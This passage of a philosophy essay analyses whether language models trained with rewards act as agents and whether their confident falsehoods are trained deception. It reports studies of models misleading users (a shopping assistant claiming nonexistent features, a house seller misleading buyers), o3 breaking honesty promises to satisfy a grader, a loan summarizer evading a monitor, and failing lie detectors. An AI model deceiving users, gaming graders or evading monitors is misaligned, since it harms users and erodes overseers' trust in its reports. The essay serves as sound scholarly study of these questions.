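Butlin mainly objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, it gave every category a probability, and gradient descent then used the correct label to adjust its weights. Some pattern of activity in the trained network will be correlated with pictures of pandas. The network has learned to answer "panda" when this pattern occurs, and it has learned this partly because of the correlation. It therefore meets all three conditions.

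Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. It has a function, but so does a heart, and a heart isn't an agent. If AlexNet acts for reasons in some very thin sense, then so do spam filters, and learning that a chat model also does would tell us little about it.

Butlin's solution starts with reinforcement learning, in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs, whereas AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. His main example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Nobody told it the correct move, and it also had to learn that a move that earns nothing now may be necessary for a high score later.

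DQN used a method called Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each action, it moves this estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state, and γ is a discount on later rewards.

Suppose a player can either take a coin worth 2 points, which ends the game, or climb a ladder, which earns nothing itself but leads to a prize worth 10. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate by half the amount in the formula. The first time the player climbs the ladder and takes the prize, the estimate for climbing stays at zero, but the estimate for taking the prize rises to 5. The second time, the formula for climbing gives 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so that estimate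 rises to 2.25, which is more than the coin is worth. The player now favours the ladder because climbing it leads to the prize.

Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value and makes it a condition of agency. On his account, an agent produces some outputs selectively in response to inputs because of a process that includes learning. Information about how outputs affect later inputs must influence this process, and the process must have the function of promoting a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

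The system doesn't have to represent where its actions lead. In a method called Monte Carlo control, it plays many complete games, averages the total reward that followed each action in each state, and favours the actions with the best averages. Climbing the ladder would score well even if nothing in the system recorded the prize at the top. Butlin thinks this kind of learning is enough for agency.

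Butlin also uses the amendment to separate functions from goals. Training can give parts of a network functions, as with AlexNet's panda pattern, but only a whole system that has learned in this more demanding way has a goal. He says his account isn't meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, so a goal of this kind isn't yet an intention.

### Predictors, frozen models and mimics

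By this standard, a model that has only learned to predict text is not an agent. During training, the next word comes from an existing text regardless of what the model predicted, so the model can't learn to exploit the effects of its outputs. When people use it to write, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, and steering the text would be useful, but its training never rewarded steering. Butlin adds that learning to consider which words might come later wouldn't make the model an agent if it did so only to predict the next word better.

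Developers often stop training a system before they put it to use, but Butlin thinks such a system can still be an agent, because its outputs result from the right kind of learning. He also thinks systems become agents gradually, as learning explains more of what they do. After a single round of ratings, most of the chat model's confidence about the composer may still come from imitating its training texts, so its confident answer would barely count as an action.

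Butlin's claim that mimics are not agents is harder to accept. Suppose someone uses supervised learning to train a network to copy everything a reinforcement learning agent does. The instrumental value of the original agent's actions explains what the copy does, but only because it helped produce the training data. The copy's own learning was not sensitive to that value. So on Butlin's view, if one chat model learned from rewards and another learned to imitate its answers, both might say "1847" in the same words, but at most one would be acting.

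Dennett's question about the two birds matters most here. Butlin defends the appeal to history by pointing out that neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning when it produces an output, so an account based only on that moment has trouble telling them apart. This argument is more helpful for distinguishing two systems that do different kinds of work than for distinguishing a mimic from the original, since the mimic does the same work and might do it in much the same way.

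### One act or many

Butlin mentions InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback, but does not decide whether it is an agent. That depends partly on what counts as one of its outputs.

If a whole answer is a single act, training on ratings resembles a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find out which of several slot machines pays best, and playing one machine doesn't change what the gambler faces next. The earlier example with three possible replies was a bandit problem. A chat model in training likewise receives a prompt, gives an answer and gets a score, and the next prompt doesn't depend on that answer. Butlin says that systems for solving such problems are not generally agents, because they don't need to exploit the effects of their outputs on later inputs.

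The analysis changes if each token is an act. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, and the score comes at the end. Suppose answers that begin with "She" usually go on to state a date and score 0.9, while answers that begin with "I'm" usually admit doubt and score 0.4. Although "She" earns no reward by itself, training makes it more likely because of what tends to follow, just as Q-learning came to favour the ladder. Butlin had said that a language system can produce outputs for the sake of later ones only if its outputs affect its inputs during training and there is a way to evaluate sequences. On this description, reward training meets both conditions.

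Unfortunately for Butlin's distinction, the two descriptions can fit the same calculation. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithms add up:

log p(y | x) = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

The simplest kind of reward training multiplies the gradient of the left-hand side by the answer's score and changes the weights accordingly. Using the gradient of the right-hand side instead gives exactly the same change, so we can describe training as reinforcing either one long act or a sequence of short ones. If the model is an agent under only one of these descriptions, its agency looks more like a result of how we divide up its output than a fact about the model.

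Some training methods use the sequence more directly. Proximal policy optimization usually uses an additional network to estimate, partway through an answer, how well the answer will score. A token gets credit if it leads to a better score than the network estimated. This is more like Q-learning, but the tokens still change only the model's own text. The case for agency is stronger when training rewards a model for how a whole conversation goes, because the user's replies become later inputs and the model can learn to say things because of their effect on the user.

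### Looking ahead

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which use a model of their environment for forward search can do what may reasonably be called acting for reasons. The contrast suggests that a minimal agent with only learned habits may not act for reasons, although Butlin claims only that forward search is sufficient.

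Forward search means working out the consequences of possible actions before choosing one. The R-Max algorithm does this with two tables that it fills in from experience. One records the expected next state for each action, and the other records the expected reward in each state. R-Max compares sequences of actions up to a fixed length and takes the first step of the best one. It would choose the ladder because, according to its tables, the ladder leads to the prize. The Q-learning system would choose the ladder because the ladder has the higher number, and it need not represent the prize at the top. In his earlier paper, however, Butlin denies that a planner is an agent if a programmer supplied its model of the environment, rather than the planner learning it.

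*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a higher standard for agency, under which the essential property of an agent is the ability to model the counterfactual outcomes of its actions. By that standard, the Q-learning system isn't an agent.

A chat model could in principle meet the higher standard. Butlin imagines a chatbot, built on a model trained on human dialogue, that is good at predicting how a user would respond to each thing it might say. If it could also evaluate the conversations that might result and use those evaluations to choose its words, it could take instrumental actions. Such a chatbot might state the composer's date without hedging because it predicted that the user would believe the date and be pleased. The model in the composer case needn't have made any such prediction, because earlier ratings could already have made the confident answer likely.

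## Telling a trained falsehood from a by-product: tests and experiments

A mismatch between what a model asserts and what it represents has a rationale only if training selected for it. Raters who like confidence make that plausible in the composer case, but the mismatch could also be a by-product, a feature whose own effects did nothing to preserve it. Dennett and McKay asked a similar question about false beliefs in people. Before we say that training selected for a mismatch, it should pass four tests:

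1. It is real: the model represents the truth, or represents its own claim as unlikely, and says otherwise.
2. It grows during the stage of training that rewards it.
3. It shrinks when the reward changes and everything else stays the same.
4. It is not a side effect of something else that training rewarded, such as fluency.

We can quickly rule out some mismatches as trained falsehoods. The small model that answered YES to every logic question did so because its cut-off was badly placed, so we needn't suppose that any reward favoured its wrong answers. The model whose stated confidence didn't reflect its own estimate had been trained only to predict text. Other cases take more work, and the first step is to determine what the reward would favour.

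### When a guess pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models with students who bluff in exams. Suppose a model gives its best guess at the composer's date a 30% chance of being right. A right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. The average score for guessing is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

so the model does better by guessing. Under this marking scheme, a guess beats "I don't know" at any confidence above zero. Now suppose that a wrong answer loses 1 point. The average score for the same guess is

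0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4

and the model does better by admitting that it doesn't know. The reason to guess has become a reason not to, although the model knows no more and no less about composers.

If a wrong answer loses k points, a guess with confidence c scores c − (1 − c)k on average. This is positive only if k is less than c/(1 − c), which is about 0.43 points at 30% confidence. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold first and using the formula to set the penalty. For example, a test could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, and deduct 0.9/0.1 = 9 points for a mistake.

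"Why Language Models Hallucinate" looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A benchmark doesn't change a model's weights, but developers want their models to do well on it and train them accordingly. Such training would favour guessing over saying "I don't know", though this doesn't show that any particular model guesses for this reason.

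It also doesn't give the wrong answers a rationale. Over ten questions like this one, a model that guesses will get about three right and seven wrong. The wrong answers score zero, just as "I don't know" would. This kind of marking selects for stating doubtful answers outright because that habit earns points when the guess is right, and the errors are by-products of the habit.

Models can make some errors without ever being rewarded for them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model trained only to predict text to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Nothing about a person's name indicates their birthday, so the model has no pattern to learn. In May 2025 they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different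 wrong dates. It may have had no internal state that marked any of these dates as false, although the variety suggests that it wasn't sure of them.

### Two cues that always went together

Knowing what a reward favours doesn't tell us what a network has learned from it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known example from 2022, in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game where the player runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so running to the right and going for the coin produced the same moves and earned the same reward. Nobody could tell from the training levels which one the agent had learned. Fodor's frog posed the same problem in a pond where every speck was a fly.

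The researchers then moved the coin, and the agent tended to run past it to the end of the level. This showed that the direction, rather than the coin, controlled its behaviour.

Training had rewarded the agent for getting the coin. The agent ran to the right because that had led it to coins, and it kept running right when the coins were moved elsewhere. So the effect that explains why a behaviour exists can differ from the cue the network uses to produce it. Højmark and colleagues report a similar mistake by a pneumonia classifier, which had learned to recognize which hospital took an X-ray instead of the signs of the disease.

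A chat model can learn to give answers that are true or answers that look true to a rater, and these are usually the same answers. They can differ when the rater is mistaken or can't check, as with questions about a little-known composer. If a model stays accurate on such questions, that is evidence that it has learned to report what it represents as true. If it becomes confidently wrong on just these questions, it may have learned to satisfy raters, or it may not know the answers. To tell which, we have to find out what the model believes.

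### Does the model believe otherwise?

This is easiest when the relevant fact is in the prompt. *Telling FIBS* (2026) calls something a knowing falsehood only if the model believes, in that context, that it is false. The falsehood is "contextual" if the transcript alone establishes that belief, and "introspective" otherwise. If a shop assistant has just read that a television lacks a feature and then tells a customer the television has it, the falsehood is contextual. The composer case is introspective because nothing in the conversation gives the date. One of the grounds *Telling FIBS* accepts for attributing a belief is that the model predicts a body of training text well and could do so only by internalizing the statement. That works for famous facts but helps little with a date that may have appeared once in the training text.

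Context can also change what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini then said it was Qwen, and the researchers found it very hard to talk it out of this. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The researchers concluded that the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its false answer was sincere, even though it looked like a lie.

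Role-play causes a different problem, because a model that is writing a scene may not be trying to deceive anyone, just as an actor who says false things on stage isn't trying to deceive the audience. One honesty benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who knows about a security breach and has to answer the President's questions. Gemini assured the President that all the documents were secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was in this situation. Role-play is a less likely explanation in the composer case, where the user asks an ordinary question.

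Even a false answer to an ordinary question may not be the one to which the model gave the highest probability. The program running a language model usually draws each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities that the model assigns. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, showed two models a log of equipment warnings and asked whether it contained more than a certain number of them. When the sampling rule allowed a false answer, about one answer in five was false. False answers appeared even when the model had given the true one a higher probability. A single false answer is therefore weak evidence of a mismatch.

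Asking the model afterwards has its own drawback, because the question changes the state one wants to know about. Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only that they had done so. When the models were later asked for their choices, their answers were spread over all ten options. They could not have settled on a particular option earlier, because the text up to the question was identical in every run. When the prompt itself specified the secret choice, the models could retain it, and they gave it about 99.9% of the probability when asked.

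It can also be unclear whether a model trained to say something false believes it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to say the sky is green might come to believe it, or might say it by reflex with no opinion about the sky. They wanted models that could be shown to believe the opposite of what they said, so they trained some to assume, for example, that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, one of these models used feminine forms for the speaker. Across unfamiliar tasks like this, the better of two base models acted on the hidden assumption 78% of the time. This is better evidence of a belief than a denial and a confession would be, because the assumption affects tasks unrelated to the lie.

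Lie detectors did badly on these models. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.5. Two detectors that read internal activations and one that reads output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on models prompted to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to lie. A language model that read the lying models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed what the model believed. They acknowledge that this is circular, since testing a lie detector requires lies that have already been detected in some other way. *Telling FIBS*, from later in 2026, reports more success, including with deception that the model does not put into words.

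None of this means that talk of a model's beliefs is empty. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number could stand for a model's belief about a question. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They assumed that the model had one degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, and that its chance of saying yes to decision j followed the rule

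logit Pr(yes) = a_j + b_j logit(z)

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, and a_j and b_j are fixed for each kind of decision. They worked out z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order. They did much less well for weaker models.

This is close to how Dennett would decide whether something has beliefs, although Smolin and Wilder leave open whether that is what belief is. Their method could also be used to look for mismatches without a probe, by inferring z from a model's bets and decisions and then checking whether what it tells a user departs from z. The inferred z and the statement would have to come from the same point in the conversation, because they also found that a model's beliefs shift while it reasons.

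### Before and after training

In the shopping experiment, Liang and colleagues measured the gap between the assistant's beliefs and its claims, and how RLHF changed that gap. Each of the 1,200 scenarios had three versions, in which the assistant's information confirmed the feature the shopper wanted, ruled it out, or did neither.

Their Bullshit Index takes its name from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who described bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth. Let p be the probability that the model gives to a statement, and let y be 1 if it claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The index is

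BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between the two. A model that always says what it believes has a correlation near 1, and a consistent liar has one near −1. Both get an index near 0, because what they say depends on what they believe. A model whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs gets an index near 1. After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285.

The measure of p comes from a separate multiple-choice question, so Shkolnikov's warning applies to it. But we know the assistant had access to the facts, because they were in its prompt, and its use of them declined too. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between what the prompt said and what the assistant claimed fell from 0.575 to 0.269. True claims increased along with false ones. When the product had the feature, the assistant said so in 97.8% of cases, up from 87.5%. It had moved towards saying yes whatever the facts were,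 whereas a liar would have more often denied that the product had the feature when it did.

A mismatch can grow even when training doesn't reward it. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, by Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), language models played four roles in conversations with a trusting listener. In one, a seller who knew the true features of a house tried to persuade a buyer to view it. The researchers estimated how far the listener's beliefs were from the truth before and after the conversation, and divided the change by the number of things the speaker had said. Of the five measures of deception they tried, this one agreed best with human judgements. The table compares two Llama models before and after the training that turned them into assistants. A higher score means the listener ended up more misled.

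| Task | 8B, before | 8B, after | 70B, before | 70B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House showing | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Appeal for charity | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Bargaining over items | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

After training, the large model misled house buyers much more, but both models misled people less about nutrition and charity. Such training changes many things at once. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the untrained model may have misled few buyers because it couldn't engage with the strategic side of selling. If so, the increase could reflect greater skill rather than a reward for misleading people. Only changing the reward could separate these possibilities.

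### Changing the reward

The models in the shopping experiment came from an earlier study, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which had also trained models under a different reward. Another language model played the shopper. It talked to the assistant, decided what to buy and compared the service with the service in another conversation. It made this comparison immediately in one version, and after learning how the purchase had turned out in the other. The starting model and the training algorithm could be the same in both.

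With immediate verdicts, the shoppers' satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked what the shopper needed, and the average eventually fell below 0, the score for buying nothing. When shoppers learned the outcome before giving a verdict, satisfaction and value rose together. In one example, a customer wanted an 8K television, but none of the three sets had 8K resolution. The model trained on immediate verdicts claimed that two of them did, while the model trained with hindsight said that none did.

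This is close to what the third test requires. The second version had no rule for punishing false statements. False promises stopped being rewarded because the shopper found out what had happened. The effect extended beyond shopping, since the hindsight models also did better than the others on a benchmark of truthful answers to general questions. However, the value of a purchase is only an indirect measure of lying, and the study did not measure the gap between the models' beliefs and their claims under each reward. The training feedback also came from a simulated shopper, although people who tried the resulting assistants did better with the hindsight version too.

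Abdulhai and colleagues changed the reward more directly. They used an algorithm called KTO to train a Llama model to sell house viewings, and varied what the training rewarded. The model's score for misleading the buyer was 0.44 when the training rewarded only success at the task, and 0.28 when it rewarded misleading the buyer as little as possible. A different algorithm with this latter reward lowered the score to 0.11.

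These results show that a penalty can make the model mislead buyers less, but they are less informative about why it misled them. A penalty can remove a by-product as easily as something that training selected for. If we penalized a model for using the letter "e", it would use the letter less, however it had come to use it. Comparison with the starting model is more informative. That model scored 0.42, and rewarding success at the task raised the score only to 0.44, a small difference when scores within each group typically varied by 0.1 or 0.2. There is little sign in this experiment that the reward for selling produced the misleading talk.

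Removing a reward is a better way to show that it produced a mismatch than adding a punishment. One could train two copies of the same model, one with raters who prefer confidence and one with raters who are indifferent to it, and compare how much more confident each model's assertions are than its internal estimates.

### What the falsehood contributes

The shopping assistant's false claims could still be a side effect of its enthusiasm. A true "yes" presumably pleases a shopper as much as a false one, so the shopper isn't pleased by the falsehood itself. The assistant also learned to mislead shoppers with statements that were literally true. Each such conversation harmed shoppers more after RLHF, by an estimated 0.89 on the value scale compared with 0.49 before.

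But suppose we compare an assistant that always says yes with one that says yes only when the product has the feature. Their answers differ only when the feature is missing, and then the first assistant's answer is false. Any extra approval it earns therefore comes from false answers, so we can't dismiss them as by-products. The wrong guesses in the exam, by contrast, earned nothing.

The same comparison helps with the composer example. One model sounds confident about everything, and another sounds just as confident when its internal estimate is high but hedges when it is low. If raters prefer confidence and can't check the date, the first model scores better only on questions where it sounds more confident than its estimate warrants. That mismatch would therefore have a rationale, whether or not the date was right.

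Falsehood contributed more in the secret-bit experiment than in any of these cases, because the reward for answering the rival depended on the report being false. A true report would have earned less, however confidently the model gave it.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. If hedged answers also tend to be clumsier, training in the composer case may have rewarded good prose and increased confidence only as a by-product. Fluency is unlikely to explain the whole preference, because Leng and colleagues found it in tests that changed only the confidence score attached to an answer. Those tests covered only the scorers, so a stricter experiment would train a chat model on comparisons between equally fluent answers and check whether it still expressed more confidence than its estimate supported.

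### Reflex or strategy

A mismatch could pass all four tests and still be a reflex. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog has given its owner a false belief, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. To find out, they suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is obviously sceptical.

Their example from machine learning is a model that summarizes loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any open mention of nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically. This fooled the monitor, which helps to explain why the habit took hold. Yet the model may never have represented the monitor or what it would detect. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely a reflex, given how narrow the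 training was.

Shkolnikov carried out something like the test with the sceptical owner. The two models played a trading system that had used inside information, and a manager called Amy asked whether it had received any. They leaned more towards concealment when Amy didn't already know, by 33 percentage points for one model and 13 for the other. But much of this difference depended on the wording. When Shkolnikov phrased the question negatively, it shrank to 8 points and 1 point.

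In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), Taylor and Bergen varied the benefit of deceiving. Their 18 models chose between two moves in a game and sent the other player a message about their choice. In one condition, a false message could help the model win. In others, nobody could win anything, or the other player had already moved, so the message couldn't matter. All the models misreported their moves in at least some conditions, and they generally did so more when it could help them. Both of these studies changed the situation described in the prompt, so they show what the models respond to now but not which rewards led them to respond that way.

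Højmark and colleagues studied models' beliefs about the reward. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents never described how a model had behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor.

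The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. As training went on, the model's honesty therefore came to depend much more on its beliefs about what the grader rewarded. The researchers changed only these beliefs, not the real reward, so this is not a direct case of the third test.

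That dependence affects whether the rationale is free-floating. If a model breaks a promise because it believes that the grader will reward it, the model represents at least part of the reason for what it does. Højmark and colleagues stress that a model can also reliably earn reward without representing reward at all. They suggest that the same model might reason about graders in coding tasks, which resemble its training, and rely on simple habits of pleasing users in ordinary chat. So the coding model might represent the reason for its broken promise, while nothing represents the reason for the chat model's confident "1847".

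## Whether an unrepresented reason can be the intention that intentionalists require

Nothing represents the reason for the chat model's confident "1847". Whether that reason could still meet the intent clause depends on what intentionalists mean by an intention to deceive oneself. They disagree about what the self-deceiver intends and how divided her mind must be for the plan to work.

### Davidson's driving test

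Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, describes Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and is about to take it again. His instructor has been discouraging. Carlos knows the examiner and trusts his own charm, but he is aware that the evidence as a whole points to another failure. The thought is painful, so he reasons that it would be better to believe he will pass. He then promotes that belief, for example by looking for encouraging evidence or turning his attention away from discouraging evidence. If this works, he believes he will pass while still thinking he has better reason to expect failure.

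Carlos's awareness of the evidence motivates him to change his mind. It also keeps him working to maintain the comforting belief afterwards, because what he knows continually threatens it. Davidson says that in the strongest cases, an unwelcome belief both causes and sustains its opposite. This support is only causal, since the thought that Carlos will fail is no evidence that he will pass.

Davidson insists that the self-deceiver must intend the deception. If someone reads a false newspaper report and believes it, he has done something on purpose and ended up with a false belief, but he has not deceived himself. If someone's wish produces a belief without his doing anything about it, Davidson counts this as wishful thinking rather than self-deception. Carlos, Davidson's example of a self-deceiver, acts in order to acquire the belief, even if he only turns his attention elsewhere.

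To explain how Carlos can keep two obviously conflicting beliefs, Davidson supposes that there is a boundary between them. Carlos normally follows the principle of believing what his total evidence supports, but his wish to avoid the painful conclusion suspends it. Introspection does not reveal this boundary, and the beliefs on either side depend on nearly all the same knowledge about driving tests. Davidson calls such boundaries conceptual aids for describing irrationality coherently.

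### A second agent, or none

David Pears divided the mind more deeply. *The irrational project* (Griffioen, 2010) illustrates Pears's theory with Agnes, whose husband Ralph comes home late smelling of perfume, with lipstick on his collar. Friends have seen him in a romantic restaurant with another woman, but Agnes still believes he is faithful. On Pears's view, she also has a cautionary belief, for instance that her trust in Ralph comes from her wish and not from the evidence. If she became conscious of this belief, she would presumably change her mind about Ralph.

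Pears thought a sub-system keeps the cautionary belief out of Agnes's consciousness. In his view, it deals with the rest of her much as one person deals with another, and might notice her weaknesses and exploit them. Griffioen compares it to a con artist who wins back a suspicious victim. Pears himself compared the idea to a man shut up below deck until the moment for action, and remarked that we might well ask how anyone could entertain it.

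Baghramian and Nicholson, in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*, report two common complaints about theories in which one part of the mind deceives another. First, a part clever enough to deceive another may also be able to deceive itself, and it would then need parts of its own. Second, if one part deceives another, it is no longer clear that anyone has deceived herself.

Talbott (1995), in *Intentional self-deception in a single coherent self*, tried to explain intentional self-deception without a second agent. Scott-Kakures (2012), in *Can You Succeed in Intentionally Deceiving Yourself?*, quotes Talbott's central idea that the self-deceiver intentionally biases her thinking in favour of p because she wants to believe p whether or not p is true. She need not believe that p is false. Talbott held that this requires no more division of the mind than we need to explain how people sing a duet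 or paint a house together.

Scott-Kakures doubts that the division is so unproblematic. Self-deceivers normally think they are trying to find the truth. When Allison dismisses the teacher's letter about her daughter, she thinks she is judging whether the teacher is reliable. If she is really carrying out a plan to believe that all is well, then, unlike people singing a duet, she is wrong about what she is doing and why.

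José Luis Bermúdez requires less of the intention. According to Scott-Kakures, Bermúdez distinguishes three things a self-deceiver might intend: to acquire a certain belief, to acquire a belief that she holds to be false, or to acquire a false belief as such. He requires only the first, so Allison could intend to believe that her daughter is doing well without having concluded that she isn't. Baghramian and Nicholson add that, for Bermúdez, a person can stop being aware of a long-term intention while she is carrying it out. Someone who knocks on a door knows what she is doing, but she doesn't have to keep the purpose of a months-long project in mind while she works on it.

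### The argument against

All four philosophers require an intention whose content is, roughly, that the self-deceiver should come to believe p. The intention must belong to her or, on Pears's theory, to a part of her. It must also guide what she does, which takes more than causing the right result. Scott-Kakures imagines a liar who tells you that p. You would not normally believe p on his word alone, but your psychic has just told you that p is true if you hear a trustworthy person assert it before midnight, so you believe it. The liar's words caused the belief he wanted you to have, but he did not intentionally deceive you, because he had no control over how you reached it.

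Intentionalists don't require the self-deceiver to be aware of her intention. Pears thought it enough that she does not recognize or admit it while she is carrying it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions disputed research which seems to show that people can pursue goals flexibly without being conscious of them. But an unconscious intention still represents its goal. A free-floating rationale is not hidden from consciousness in this way, because there is no representation of it to hide. The case against using one as an intention is therefore short:

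1. The intent clause requires the self-deceiver to have an intention to bring about the belief.
2. Anyone who has an intention represents its goal.
3. Nobody and nothing represents a free-floating rationale.
4. So a free-floating rationale cannot be the intention that the clause requires.

The first step restates the clause, and the third follows from the definition of a free-floating rationale. The conclusion is only that the rationale is not the intention. Allison may still have an intention, and her tendency to explain away bad news may still have a rationale, perhaps that it kept her ancestors calm.

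Pears's theory does not solve this problem. He put into the sub-system everything outside a person's consciousness that we need to explain what she says and does, and we may need the rationale to explain why Allison has her tendency. But he was describing states of the person, such as beliefs and desires, which can influence her behavior from within, and her ancestors' calm is not a state of Allison.

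Anyone who wants to resist the argument must therefore reject or weaken the second step, or show that the reason is not really free-floating.

### A difference of degree

Dennett would reject the second step's sharp contrast, since he thinks that real intentions differ from mere imitations only in degree. Veit, Dewhurst and colleagues (2019), including Dennett, also doubt in *The Rationale of Rationalization* that a principled line separates genuine talk of beliefs and agents from talk that only treats things as if they had beliefs. If intentions and rationales are both just patterns that make sense of behaviour, it seems arbitrary to accept one and reject the other.

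Davidson's view of principles gives this reply some unexpected support. He thinks a person can have a principle, such as the rule about total evidence, without being aware of it or able to put it into words. Having the principle consists mainly in thinking as it prescribes. If Carlos can have a principle this way, perhaps he can have an intention the same way, without any internal representation of its goal.

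Even if Allison's intention is only a pattern in what she does, it should still show in how she copes when her usual method fails. For example, she finds another place for the letters if her usual drawer is full, and she lets the phone ring if the teacher calls. A rationale supports different predictions. The rationale for eyespots helps us predict where moths will lack them, but not what a single moth will do when a bird ignores its spots. The broken-wing display would have the same rationale even if plovers kept performing it for a fox that had stopped paying attention. On this view, an intention is a pattern in an individual's behaviour and a rationale is a pattern in a history of selection, so either can exist without the other.

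Davidson's view of the mind also makes it harder to have an intention than the reply suggests. He holds that a belief or an intention has its content only because of its connections with many others. A belief that it is about to rain would hardly be that belief if it never inclined someone who wanted to stay dry to take an umbrella. An intention to believe that one's daughter is doing well makes sense only in someone with beliefs about daughters, schools and evidence. Neither natural selection nor gradient descent has any such network of beliefs and intentions.

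It isn't certain that a chat model has intentions. In the introduction to Davidson's book, his widow, the philosopher Marcia Cavell, writes that, for Davidson, someone who knows only a computer's program may find ends or strategies represented in it, but isn't yet entitled to say that the computer has them. The computer would also need a largely rational network of concepts acquired through dealings with the world. So on his view, finding a representation of a goal inside a chat model would not be enough to show that the model has that goal.

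The appeal to degrees also faces a dilemma. If a model's behaviour is flexible enough for us to say that it intends something, then it represents a goal in the only sense in which Dennett thinks anyone does, and the reason is no longer free-floating. If its behaviour is not flexible enough, the reason may be free-floating, but there is no intention. For some cases in between, "sort of" may be the most accurate answer, but a model that sounds confident about composers whatever the circumstances is unlikely to be one of them.

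### A reason of the model's own

Another reply starts from Dretske's idea that learning can make a reason the learner's own. The best candidate for such a learner is still the model that learned to misreport a secret bit to a rival. On Dretske's theory, one of the model's states represents the bit, and the model reports a 0 because of what that state represents. This reason belongs to a subject, the model, and guides what it does.

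The model's state, however, has the wrong content. Davidson distinguishes two ways of having a reason to believe something. Carlos has evidence that he will fail, which is a reason to think it true. He also has a reason to become someone who believes he will pass, because he would be less miserable. An intention to deceive oneself depends on a reason of the second kind. The model's state is more like Carlos's evidence, since it represents the bit as a 1. It does not represent anything the model is to bring about, let alone a change in the model's own beliefs.

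The reward doesn't supply the required intention either. Butlin allows that a system can acquire a goal through the right kind of learning, though he doesn't mean that it has the goal in mind. The secret-bit model was rewarded for what it told the rival, whatever it believed itself, so at most its goal was to give the rival a false report. That may be enough for something like a lie, but the intent clause requires an intention about what the model itself will believe.

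A model that predicted the effects of its answers before choosing one would come closer to having the intention that intentionalists require, because it would represent an outcome. It might also represent its own later beliefs. But then an ordinary represented goal would meet the intent clause, rather than a free-floating rationale.

### The faked diary

Other intentionalists place the deceiver and the deceived at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an official who has done something illegal. She destroys the records and fakes diary entries and emails that clear her, expecting to forget that she has done so. When investigators question her a year later, she has forgotten, and she sincerely concludes from her own forgeries that she was not involved.

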